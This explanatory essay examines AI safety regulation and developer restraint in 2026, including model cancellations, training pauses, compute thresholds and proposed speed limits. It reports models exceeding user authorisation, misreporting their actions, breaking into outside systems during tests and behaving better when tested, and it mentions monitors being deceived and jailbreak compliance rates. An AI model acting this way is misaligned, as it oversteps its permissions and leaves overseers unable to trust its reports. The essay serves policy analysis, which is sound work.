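The managers then gave the number of business processes, up to ten, in which they would use AI the following year. The average was about 3.4. Reading about the bill lowered it by 0.55, or 16%, and reading about existing laws lowered it by at least as much. The managers who read about existing laws had only been reminded of lawsuits that were already possible, which weakens the case for blaming new regulation. Reading about their own industry's regulator had no clear effect.

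Managers who read about regulation planned to divide their AI budgets differently, but not to spend less overall. Those who read about the bill gave an extra 3 percentage points of their AI budgets to developing a strategy, which would raise spending on strategy from roughly $15,000 to $18,000 in a typical budget of $100,000. Most of the extra money came out of the budgets for training employees and buying AI from other companies. Across the whole sample, plans for patents, joint research and new products did not change significantly.

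All four treatment groups rated safety and accidents as more important than the control group did. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), concentrated on these attitudes and on plans to adopt AI. The managers also divided their budgets among six categories, such as research, hiring and computing, but none was safety. The results therefore don't show whether managers who worried more about accidents would have spent anything on preventing them.

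Lee and colleagues found that regulation made health care managers more likely to plan AI patents and retail managers less likely, though these differences between industries are tentative. They found no such effect in transport, but each of the five groups had only about 46 transport managers, too few to detect a moderate effect.

These are also only stated intentions. The managers answered in about seven minutes, just after reading about regulation, and risked none of their own money. A manager facing a real law would ask a lawyer what it required. Most importantly, the managers worked for companies that might use AI, whereas frontier safety laws apply to the few companies that train the most capable models.

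### When developers held their own models back

In the autumn of 2026, three frontier developers gave up time or capability for safety. Because they made these sacrifices, their decisions are better evidence than a survey. As far as outsiders know, no law required them. The decisions therefore show what a company does when it takes a safety requirement seriously, but a company is unlikely to impose a requirement on itself that would be too burdensome to meet.

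OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). It cancelled the launch in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

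When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it still had new products to sell. It also kept the base model, the expensive part of the work. Davis (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that OpenAI planned to use that base model for further research, investigate the failures and strengthen its monitoring. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited two months at most. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

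Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's engineers found out why the model deceived people or just trained its successor until it passed the tests. It is also unclear how much catastrophic risk influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. A coding agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did is a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have withheld it too. Officials may also have influenced the decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both face a voluntary federal review whose details nobody has published.

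Anthropic's first pause in training followed the July incidents in which its models acted without authorisation during tests. The company stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that most of that training had resumed by September. Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

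On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

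Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Constantin adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because Amodei said the first group would stay in safety work indefinitely, whereas the delay could end in January. However, some of the staff will work on security rather than on making AI behave well, and better security prevents the theft of a dangerous model without making the model less dangerous.

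A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next six weeks refining them anyway. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could check this, which isn't possible from an announcement alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards and alignment among its priorities, so the company might have done some of this work without a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is sceptical of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. He thinks it sometimes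 does, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the claim that any slowdown frightens investors, because the shares had been trading for just eleven days and rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend. Amodei had also proposed legal limits on Anthropic's competitors in the same essay.

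The company also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Safety researchers can use the model immediately, which gives them a two-week lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that these waits would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models, and even that assumes no progress during the waits.

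During the 14-day wait, researchers would keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 10% faster, they would lose about 1.3 days of progress. If it would double their speed, they would lose seven days. The rule therefore delays research very little after a small improvement and more after a big one, when people most need time to test. Amodei wants a law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. As with a ban on recursive self-improvement, it would be hard to say which research such a rule covers. Better software for filtering training data, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

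The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a less capable model rather than a delay. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

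Moonshot had a good reason to act before training, because it planned to let anyone download the model, and people can remove safeguards added later from their own copies. In a 2025 experiment with small models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models still lacked that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, though they could use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Hacking skill is probably harder to remove, because a model learns much of it by learning to write and fix software. The score of 81% fits that explanation. But nobody outside Moonshot can compare the two versions on other tasks to see what else the model lost, and attackers may eventually restore some of the missing skill.

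### Training just below a threshold

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to change how they build a model without making it any safer. For a standard language model, the number of operations in training is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers a model learns. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. One more trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10²⁵. A developer could therefore escape the strictest duties by giving up 6% of the data, which would barely affect the model's performance.

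It is hard to tell how often developers do this. If many did, models would cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it, like the dip in innovation among French companies with just under 50 employees. But most leading developers don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to show such a pattern. If an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

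The threshold hasn't stopped the leading companies from exceeding it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. Developers may also use less compute for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because refining a smaller model had become a better use of its chips. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and strong reasons to economise.

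The chip industry provides a much clearer case of a company staying just below a limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were very powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was nearly identical but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and its engineers put a lot of work into organising the training so that the slower connections mattered less.

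The American export limit on chips' connection speed redirected research towards getting around it. The government dropped the connection speed test a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new rule. Export controls are meant to slow a rival down, so Nvidia and DeepSeek had more to gain from working around them than most developers would from avoiding a safety report. But the case suggests that if a rule depends on a single technical number, engineers will look for ways around it.

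### How much research is about safety?

Safety is a small part of AI research, though the share depends on what counts as safety. In 2024, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, using a broad definition that included work on making systems more reliable. The annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over those years, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly.

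Public and philanthropic funding for AI safety is small by the industry's standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government bodies in the field, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research early that year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The British institute's annual budget was less than 2% of that. These figures predate the enormous growth in AI spending during 2026, so the present shares may be quite different.

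AI companies probably spend the most on safety, but they don't publish comparable accounts. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that amount. Anthropic's transfer of well over 100 people to safety work may be worth more than many grants, but outsiders can't calculate how much the share of its staff working on safety changed unless the company says how many did so before.

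There is little evidence that any law has changed these figures. The rise in safety articles up to 2022 came before any frontier AI law. No law required the British government to fund its institute. SB 53 doesn't require developers to spend a minimum amount on safety research, and Anthropic's transfers were voluntary. Fear of stricter laws may have encouraged some of this work, but so may the hacking incidents of July 2026 and pressure from the companies' own staff.

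A government could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their compute on safety, like the 25% in Gan's economic model. It would need a definition of safety work that companies couldn't stretch. Nolan notes that "alignment" covers both following a user's instructions and respecting human values. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions well, so a developer could reach the required share partly by relabelling product work as safety.

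### Have China's content rules led to better methods?

A strict rule might also push developers towards a better way of building AI, as the CFC treaty pushed chemists towards substitutes. In *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that this could happen in China. He argued that if the government banned chatbots for departing from the Communist Party's views, companies would have to solve a version of the alignment problem. He thought they might start by using large numbers of badly paid workers, but might eventually invest in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules, and overtake the West.

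China's rules took effect in August 2023, and a technical standard the following February set out tests. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit supports Marcus's argument, because a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

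But companies found cheaper ways to comply than inventing a new kind of AI. They filter their training data, block forbidden words and adjust the finished model. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in January 2025, users of the company's app saw it start to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then delete the answer, evidently because of a separate filter. The downloaded model didn't have that filter, but it still often evaded such questions or repeated the official view. Within about a month, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer them, and reported that its reasoning was as good as before.

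The rules don't seem to have made Chinese models better at resisting other kinds of misuse either. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The center may be biased, since it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, but the result is unsurprising if DeepSeek's engineers were mainly preparing for a different test.

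The leading Chinese models are still large language models, like the American ones, so the move to neurosymbolic AI that Marcus imagined hasn't happened. Regulation may still have had a smaller effect, because Chinese companies have had several years of practice at removing forbidden material from training data, and Moonshot used the same basic method on cyberattacks. Moonshot might have learned it anyway, since American developers filter their data too. Marcus proposed that Western governments set very high standards for truthfulness and punish companies whose models defame people or spread harmful misinformation on a large scale. That might make chatbots more accurate, but it wouldn't stop a model from giving accurate instructions for making a virus.

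## How strict must a rule be to assure safety, and would it halt development?

Stricter rules usually delay development more and assure more safety, but not in proportion. A rule can delay development by months and assure very little, and changing one number in a law can turn a year's delay into a ban. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things that safe development depends on: learning to make each new level of AI safe, judging how risky it is, and holding development back when the risk is too high. Disclosure and testing mainly help people judge the risk, while speed limits and blocking powers hold development back. No law can make researchers discover how to control a more capable system, so a law that doesn't forbid the system can only give them time and a reason to use that time well.

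### What disclosure and testing can assure

A disclosure rule delays almost nothing, because a company can write its reports while its researchers keep working. It also does little to assure safety, since a company may accurately describe a dangerous model and then release it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends disclosure as the right law for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law would probably have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because models had become so good at hacking.

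Disclosure is more useful if someone checks it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% for research that doesn't improve capabilities. Although such figures don't show whether a model is safe, without them a government would struggle to enforce a limit on research, and companies would have little reason to believe a rival that promised to slow down.

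Testing takes time and finds faults, but it can't show that none remain. Suppose a model has 100 faults, each appearing on average once in 10,000 uses, and testers run it 10,000 times. They will probably find about 63 faults and miss 37. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, each missed fault will appear about 10,000 times a day. Testers also look mainly for faults they can imagine, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in use. In 2026, models from several leading developers broke into outside systems during tests, which the developers' earlier testing had not prevented.

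A rule that requires testing before release slows development more if it also bars the company from using the model internally during the tests. Suppose each new model needs two months of outside tests. If the company's researchers can meanwhile use the model to build its successor, customers get every model two months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the rule forbids internal use too, the researchers have to work with an older model for two months in every generation, and the delays add up.

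Auditors inside a company can notice things that tests miss, such as researchers skipping a safety check. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison also shows the limits of the idea, because the Federal Reserve concluded in 2023 that its supervisors had found some of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

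### Approval depends on the number

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that governments should set a fixed limit on risk and prohibit the deployment of any AI system until its developer has shown that the risk is below that limit. He has suggested that the limit for human extinction might be around one in 100 million a year. Nuclear regulators similarly expect the operator of a power station to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely in any given year. If AI developers say that nobody knows how to show this for their systems, Russell thinks governments should refuse permission rather than drop the requirement.

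Critics reply that this is a ban. Testers would need about 300 million years of accident-free use to establish such a rate directly. Nuclear engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If three safeguards each fail one time in 500, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in 125 million. This method is hard to apply to AI because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards may not be independent. A model that can deceive one monitor can probably deceive the others. If whatever defeats one safeguard always defeats the other two, all three will fail together one time in 500.

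Russell accepts that the rule would keep today's most capable systems off the market until their developers could meet the limit. He hopes it would push them to build a different kind of AI, designed from the start so that people can prove things about its behaviour. Whether that works depends, as it did with replacing CFCs, on whether a safer kind exists that can do the same work. Russell and his critics largely agree that no developer could meet the limit now, but they disagree about what developers should be free to do in the meantime. The answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people lose by waiting.

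A looser limit would allow development to continue. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the government might require each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, more than ten million times Russell's figure. Three such companies would together create a risk of about 30% that year. Both proposals make approval depend on a numerical limit, but Russell's would probably stop frontier development at once, while the looser one would allow a level of danger that few people would accept from a power station.

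Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, called this cap their best guess at the ideal system, but conceded that assessing the risk is subjective. In November their colleague Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued against relying on safety cases at all for now, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe. Westover thinks assessors would be more likely to approve too much than to approve nothing, because the evidence would be confusing and the pressure to continue would be strong. Companies would then go on as before, with official approval. Critics of regulation conclude from the same problem that assessors would approve nothing.

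Whether a rule halts development can depend on who has the burden of proof. If the law tells assessors to refuse approval whenever the evidence is inconclusive, and they obey, the rule is close to a ban. If the government must prove a model is dangerous before blocking it, as under the blocking power in the Senate draft, the rule may block very little.

Westover also objects that safety cases come too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not plan to brake at the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. A company can also create danger without deploying anything, for example if a thief steals its methods. Both points favor slowing down before any particular model fails a test.

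### The speed limits proposed in 2026

Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. In a June essay, he proposed regulating AI like aviation, with outside testers examining every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The essay gives no number for unacceptable risk, so the rule could be mild or severe depending on who applied it.

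In September he added the embedded evaluators and called for slower progress in general. He wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on a pace, and the United States to seek some coordination with China. In November, Amodei proposed a law built on five principles, including risk assessments and a speed limit. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, which is earlier than most existing laws require. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it obeys the law. This would give companies a reason to do more than the minimum, but it would preserve the uncertainty about lawsuits that worried opponents of SB 1047.

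Under the speed limit in the November essay, a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to distinguish ordinary help from AI, such as writing code to filter data, from a system that builds its own successor without people understanding what it does.

The AI Futures Project's August proposals included three other ways to slow development, which don't require anyone to estimate the risk of a particular model:

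- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, for example 70% and 25%, which would leave 5% for everything else
- a ban on using any model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ended

California legislators took up two of these ideas on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises two of the bills. AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53, lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would set a speed limit. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sponsors both.

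*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main parts of SB 27. The first caps the share of its compute that a company may use for frontier research. The second is a deployment lag, a period after a model's last change when the company may sell the model, test it and use it for safety or security work, but may not use it to automate frontier research. Both would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could slow progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

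SB 27 leaves both numbers blank. If a company already uses 64% of its compute for research, a cap of 60% would hardly affect it, while a cap of zero would be a moratorium. Predicting now that the bill will halt AI research, or that it will do nothing, requires guessing which numbers legislators will choose.

The maximum fine is also partly blank. It would be the larger of $1 million and an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, per violation per day. A company that broke the cap for a month could therefore be fined $30 million or more, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

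### Would these limits gain enough time?

The people most afraid of AGI say the proposals do too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by only 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets a similar result for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research at 15% of compute would gain about a year.

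| Rule or action | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait before research use | AI that does nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait before research use | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| A 60-day wait before research use | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
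| A 60 to 90 day wait before research use | AI that does nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| A 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not independent. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used the group's model. The group expects very rapid progress, so its estimates may be wrong if AI improves more slowly. Lifland also describes them as medians with a lot of uncertainty.

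A short wait slows research only a little at first, when progress is slower. Suppose new models double the speed of research every six months. A two-month lag leaves researchers working at 79% of the speed they could have reached. If models double the speed every month, the same lag leaves researchers at 25%. A waiting period slows research most when progress is fastest, which is why a 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days.

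A cap on the share of compute used for research, by contrast, has most of its effect at the start. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example cut research from 64% of its compute to 15%, it would immediately lose more than three quarters of its research compute. If its total compute doubled every six months, its research compute would return to the original level after about a year, but without the cap it would by then have been over four times as high. Gan's race model gives a shorter delay than Larsen and Dean do, about seven months for a cut from 50% to 15%. Lifland and colleagues like SB 27 because it combines a limit that slows progress immediately with one whose effect grows later.

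Lifland and colleagues also point out that a company might avoid the lag and the cap, which cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by doing its research with smaller models. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just below the threshold may already be better than the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. The company would then lose almost nothing by obeying the law. They want legislators to remove or revise this exemption. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated this weakness.

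SB 27 may also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks there is about an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the bill would take effect. His colleagues expect it later that year. Newsweek notes that the draft federal bill could conflict with some of California's proposals, so SB 27 might not last.

Whether a year is too little depends on what safety researchers would do with it. Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough to study. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, since studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a cap on compute might be nearly enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years,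 in which case all the limits in the table are too weak.

### Can anyone define a speed limit?

Another criticism is that nobody can say what such a rule forbids. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the idea of choosing how fast AI develops but complains that "no one knows what that means". This vagueness lets opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and lets supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would produce.

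The hardest part is separating capabilities research from everything else. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes models even slightly more capable, even safety work with that side effect. They admit that they can't define this crisply and that there are many borderline cases. A broad definition would discourage some safety research, because that research would use up part of a small allowance, but a narrow one would let companies relabel capabilities work as something else.

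Under the AI Futures Project's August proposal, auditors would only check that a company published nearly all the code and results from its safety allocation. They would not have to decide whether the work was really about safety. A company that used the allocation to improve capabilities would be giving its discoveries to competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. This method is better suited to enforcing a minimum for safety research than a waiting period, because a waiting period has to cover secret work too.

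Compute is also hard to count consistently. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are equally useful for research, but it counts twice as many operations for each new chip. If it uses 60 old chips for research, it reports 20% of its compute. If it uses 60 new ones, it reports 40%. A 20% cap would therefore let it use twice as many chips for research if it chose old ones. Independent checks of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

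A company might also outsource its research. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without lag, and the large developer could then buy the start-up or its results.

These problems are serious, but other laws have them too. Tax authorities can't define income in a way that settles every case, yet they still collect most of what companies owe. However, a tax dispute can take years without doing much harm, whereas a dispute about a 90-day wait could outlast the wait. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is close enough to justify that risk.

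### Limiting the danger and the delay at once

A government might want to promise voters that AI will never become too dangerous and promise companies that it won't delay them for too long. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a government could keep both promises. The first promise is a ceiling on the hazard. The second is a deadline that lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months come from an estimate of how long a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leading companies stopped.

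Gan again uses the scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from use alone, so a catastrophe would happen after about eleven days on average.

Dividing 2.82 by 0.0492 gives about 57, so researchers have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. Halving the danger five times would make it 32 times smaller, and halving it six times would make it 64 times smaller. The number of halvings they need is

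log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8.

Gan assumes that each halving would take about 2.9 months if companies used all their compute for safety research. The whole reduction would therefore take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the original 18 plus the extra 12), so there is enough time.

But suppose safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes. The same reduction would take 34.4 months, and no plan could fit it into 30. The lowest productivity at which both promises could possibly hold is 17.2 / 30, or 57% of the assumed level. (It is a coincidence that 57 appears twice.)

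Even 57% is too optimistic, because companies that used all their compute for safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore proposes a plan that leaves some compute for development. The companies spend the first year entirely on safety research. By then their compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it equals half of what they had at the start. They can then carry out the original 18 months of development at the original speed while using the other seven eighths for safety. This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't offer a working plan or prove that none exists.

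The plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% at that minimum productivity, but customers would get no AI services for 30 months. Gan calculates that they would lose all the value of those services in the first two years and 13% of it over five years. These figures understate the difficulty for the companies, which would have to pay for a rapidly growing supply of chips without any revenue. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, a milder plan would be enough. The companies would stop for 7.5 months and then serve customers with 39% of their compute. Customers would lose about 4% of the value over five years, though still about half of it in the first two.

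Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense. Researchers can count the faults they have fixed, but they don't know how much each fix lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Gan's figure rests on the AI Futures Project's judgment. Amodei believes today's models have made safety research far more productive than a few years ago. Gan treats Amodei's view as grounds for optimism, but not as an estimate a regulator could use.

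A government that doesn't know the productivity can't guarantee both that companies stay under the ceiling and that the delay stays within a set limit. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows companies just enough to stay under the ceiling delays them by 12 months if productivity is as assumed, 25 months if it is half that, and 52 months if it is a quarter.

If the government instead fixes the speed of development, as SB 27 would, it can predict the delay more accurately than the danger. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In that case, a 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points, because the delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models.

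The calculation also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed were 10% instead of 75%, meeting the ceiling would take only about six months of full-time safety research, by the same arithmetic. So people who think AI is less dangerous can reasonably expect a risk limit to cause less delay, though they are often the ones who warn that it would halt development.

Meeting the ceiling would not make AI safe in the ordinary sense. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than if development ran at full speed. The risk is much lower under Gan's plan because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would be a clearer promise to the public than a monthly limit.

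Gan also examines when companies should pause. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best if it starts immediately, cutting the risk from 75% to 15%. Amodei's argument about bacteria suggests waiting for better models to study. Gan tests a case that favours waiting, in which safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. The best pause then starts about nine months in and leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 30% left by an immediate pause. In the main scenario, a pause that begins in the last month or so of the 18 months makes a catastrophe more likely, because the models already in use are so dangerous. If these figures are roughly right, pausing too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late.

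### The case for a halt

Some people think no speed limit would be enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed it. So did Russell, who described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, the statement would require much the same thing as his risk limit.

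Politicians have since turned the idea into bills. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on the same day as SB 27, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would formally allow companies to build AGI but might restrict them in practice, because a system that matched people at AI research could help build something far more capable within months.

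The most detailed plan comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that limit. Countries would also register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and prohibit research that could make superintelligence possible with less compute. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers think the treaty would have been technically enough to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it then, but they accept that the political will did not exist.

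Such a treaty is meant to halt frontier development, which is the effect critics usually object to in safety rules. Unlike the milder rules, it could assure safety even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, provided that every important country complied and that 10²⁴ operations remained too few to build one as methods improved.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that people worry far too much about overregulating AI. She thinks a bad rule usually causes an unintended delay, which is trivial compared with the harm from regulating too little.

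Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His argument therefore relies on Anthropic judging its own ability correctly while it has a great deal of money at stake. Mowshowitz thinks that even the safety standard Anthropic wants other companies to copy is "woefully inadequate".

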